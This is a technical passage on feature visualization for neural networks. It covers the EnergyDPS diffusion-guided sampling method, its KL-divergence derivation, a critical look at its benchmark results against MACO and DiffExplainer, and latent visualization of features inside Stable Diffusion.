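### The closest distribution at a given activation

Zhou and colleagues ask for a distribution of images q that excites the feature but otherwise stays close to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = average, over images drawn from q, of ln(q(x)/p(x)).

It is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large if q often produces images that are very rare under p.

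The task is to find the q with the smallest KL(q‖p) among all distributions with average activation m. The answer has the form

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is chosen so that the average activation is m. To see why, take the logarithm of q_β/p, which is βs(x) − ln Z. For any other distribution q, splitting ln(q/p) into ln(q/q_β) + ln(q_β/p) and averaging over q gives

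KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − ln Z.

The last two terms are the same for every q with average activation m. The first term is never negative and is zero only for q = q_β, so q_β is the closest distribution. The average activation rises steadily with β, so a suitable β exists for any m that is above the natural average and that the tilted distributions can reach.

In energy terms, q_β is the Gibbs distribution for

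E(x) = −ln p(x) − βs(x).

Zhou and colleagues call s itself the energy, so in their usage the search raises the energy.

A small example shows what this distribution contains. Suppose a feature has activation 0 in 90 percent of photographs, 1 in 9 percent and 2 in 1 percent, and we want an average of 1. Keeping only the photographs with activation 1 gives a KL divergence of 2.41. The closest distribution has a divergence of only 1.27, with probabilities of about 34, 32 and 34 percent for the three groups. A third of its images do not activate the feature at all, because the condition constrains only the average. A high β makes such images rare, but it also moves the distribution further from natural images.

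The same equation shows how much further the distribution must move from the prior when only prompts can change it. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4), a Gaussian prior around (0, 0) and β = 1, the closest distribution to the prior with an average activation of 25 is centred on (3, 4), at a divergence of 12.5. If prompts can shift only the first pixel, the distribution has to be centred on (8.33, 0) to reach the same average activation, and its divergence is 34.7. The difference of 22.2 equals KL(q‖q_β), the divergence of the distribution the prompts allow from the one we wanted. Every picture now has a very bright first pixel, and the pictures don't show that the unit gives more weight to the second.

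### How far the minimum is from a typical sample

Zhou and colleagues object to displaying the energy minimum because typical samples lie far from it. When the two-pixel Gaussian is extended to 150,528 pixel values, the distance is about 388 units, or √150,528, because each value of a sample typically differs from the minimum by about 1. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 386 and 390 units from the minimum.

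The density is highest at the minimum, by a factor of about e⁷⁵²⁶⁴ compared with a typical sample, but there is so little volume near the minimum that samples practically never fall there. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of a sample landing within half the typical distance of the minimum is below e⁻²¹¹⁶⁸. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is too improbable to ever see in practice.

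The minimum can still be useful. In the Gaussian example, it is also the average of all samples, and a linear unit's activation on it equals the unit's average activation over those samples. The objection matters more for a good model of photographs, whose samples contain fur, leaves and shadows, because the model's most probable image may be unusually plain and leave out features that appear in nearly every photograph.

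### EnergyDPS

To draw samples from q_β, Zhou and colleagues adapted an earlier method called diffusion posterior sampling and named their version EnergyDPS. It starts from pure noise and repeats these steps for i = N down to 1:

1. Estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the noisy image x_i.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step, with z as fresh Gaussian noise:

   x′ = [√α_i (1 − ᾱ_{i−1}) x_i + √ᾱ_{i−1} (1 − α_i) x̂₀] / (1 − ᾱ_i) + σ_i z.

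3. Add the gradient of the activation:

   x_{i−1} = x′ + ζ_i β ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x_i.

Here α_i is ᾱ_i/ᾱ_{i−1}, σ_i sets the amount of fresh noise and ζ_i is a step size.

The samples follow q_β only approximately. Many clean images could lie under the noise in x_i, and exact sampling would require the gradient of

ln (average of exp(βs(x₀)) over those images).

EnergyDPS replaces this with β times the activation of their average, x̂₀. The two gradients are the same for a linear unit and a Gaussian prior, but they can differ for other units. Suppose there are only two photographs, x = 1 and x = −1, and the unit computes x². It responds equally to both, so no guidance is needed. But under heavy noise, x̂₀ is close to 0, where the unit's response is low, and EnergyDPS still pushes the image away from 0.

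Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the approximation. One could train another network to predict the exact correction, but it would need retraining for each feature and each β, which is impractical for thousands of features.

They also switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap c. This effectively replaces s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and c, so the target distribution is no longer q_β.

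In a two-dimensional test where the prior was known exactly, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the prior than either a search with a regularizer or a selection of the most activating points. But the regularizer only favored points that were higher up, which has nothing to do with the prior, so the test provides little evidence about well-chosen regularizers.

### Tests on a hundred features

In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS against DiffExplainer and MACO on 100 randomly chosen DINOv3 features with high activations. MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency. They tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four photographs that excite it most. They measured image quality automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. They also showed four people and two language models sets of four images without naming the method that had made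 them. The people and models described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear that common element was from 1 to 4.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

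EnergyDPS came first on every measure of quality and clarity, though its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The accompanying text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as similar to MACO's, but the reported scores are not similar. NRQM was designed to grade enlarged images, and neither automatic measure depends on the feature being visualized. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored well above MACO in an early layer (0.72 against 0.44), but both scored 0.43 in a later one.

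The human ratings look less decisive when broken down by person:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

These figures average 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which differ slightly from the published overall scores. All four raters preferred EnergyDPS to both other methods. But the third rater gave almost every MACO set the lowest possible score, and without this rater the gap between MACO and EnergyDPS shrinks from about 0.9 to about 0.3. EnergyDPS's advantage over DiffExplainer is more consistent across raters.

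The developers of EnergyDPS ran this comparison themselves and call it a pilot study. They published no ratings for photographs, which had helped people more than synthetic images in most earlier experiments. The ratings measure how clear the images look, not whether they help people predict the feature's activation.

The two methods that use prompts, DEXTER and DiffExplainer, did worse than direct guidance in different ways. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's freer prompts reached high activations, but its images often showed different things from the photographs that activate the same feature. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the limits of prompts, but the two methods also used different image models, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

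### The cost of a sample

Generating one image on a single H100 GPU took 48 seconds with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS and 217 with DiffExplainer. Generating four EnergyDPS images for each of 10,000 features would take about 44 days on that GPU.

Finding the photographs that activate a feature most strongly took 4,252 seconds, because the program ran all of ImageNet through the network. This overstates the time needed per feature when many are studied, because a single pass can record the activations of all features at once. Divided among 10,000 features, the search would take less than half a second each.

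### How much the prior decides

Because diffusion models can generate almost any image, it is harder to tell which parts of a picture the feature required. Zhou and colleagues guided samples with both a feature's activation and a score for how well the image matched a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The second objective had determined most of what the pictures showed, with little effect on the activation. Zhou and colleagues intended this as a warning about additional objectives, but a prior can have the same effect.

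Zhou and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still higher than for MACO or DiffExplainer, and NRQM fell only from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior makes the explanations worse. The result also shows that the quality scores cannot be used to detect a prior that supplies the wrong content, since a model trained only on faces is a poor choice for 100 random features.

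Zhou and colleagues compared only the quality scores of images from the two priors. It would be more useful to look for what the images have in common, as Wang and Ponce did with two generators for the same monkey neuron. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss patterns that matter to the network but do not occur in photographs.

Sampling also does not remove the problem of looking only at extreme activations. For one feature, unguided samples from the diffusion model had an average activation of 0.001, compared with about 16 for guided samples. The guided samples therefore come from the extreme end of the feature's range, where Oikarinen and Weng found only a small share of a unit's total effect.

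Lowering β shows the rest of the activation range. For a feature related to tennis, samples with low activation showed green surfaces and white lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the background became more varied. A single image of the peak, or a set of samples drawn only at high β, would have suggested that the feature detects balls.

### Features inside a diffusion model

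Diffusion models contain hidden features of their own. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted activation maximization to study them in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. The researchers call their method latent visualization by optimization. It searches for a single latent z that minimizes

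E(z) = −s(noisy z, t) + penalties,

where t is the noise level at which the model is working.

A feature may respond to different things at different levels of the model's 1,000 noise levels. The program therefore records how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each level and runs a separate search for each of up to three peaks. During a search, it can add fresh noise to z before every pass through the model, because the model was trained on noisy input at that level. This helped only some features, so the researchers ran the search with and without the added noise and kept the better result for each feature.

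The penalties include total variation and two terms designed for latents. One penalizes values outside the range from −3 to 3, which the decoder rarely saw in training. The other is

|mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|.

This term keeps the search at the distance from zero where real latents typically lie, while still producing a single best image. The latents roughly follow a standard Gaussian, whose density peaks at zero, but real latents have a standard deviation near 1 and so lie far from that peak. Without the term, minimizing the energy could therefore lead to a latent unlike a typical sample.

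The search also needs a suitable starting image, which the researchers had the model generate while they artificially strengthened the feature. Every search they tried without this start ended in high-frequency noise. Some of the final content could therefore come from the starting image. For a feature that produced human figures, however, the starting images were mostly a uniform grey-blue, so the search itself must have added the figures. At one of this feature's three noise levels, the result stayed plain and resembled the starting image.

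Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared sparse autoencoder features with the layer's ordinary channels. One channel produced a mixture of fur, eyes, noses and paws, and the pictures that activated it showed dogs, cats and bears. Another produced butterfly shapes at one noise level and noise at two others. The autoencoder features more often produced clear subjects, such as roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. The researchers attribute this difference to the autoencoder, but they used different penalties and steering strengths for the two groups and judged all the results by eye.

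Synthesizing an image for the most interesting feature produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at all three noise levels. The generated pictures that activated the feature had no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal layout was hard to notice without the synthesized image. Mirroring those pictures would be a simple way to test whether the feature responds to the diagonal, because it reverses the diagonal and leaves the objects intact.
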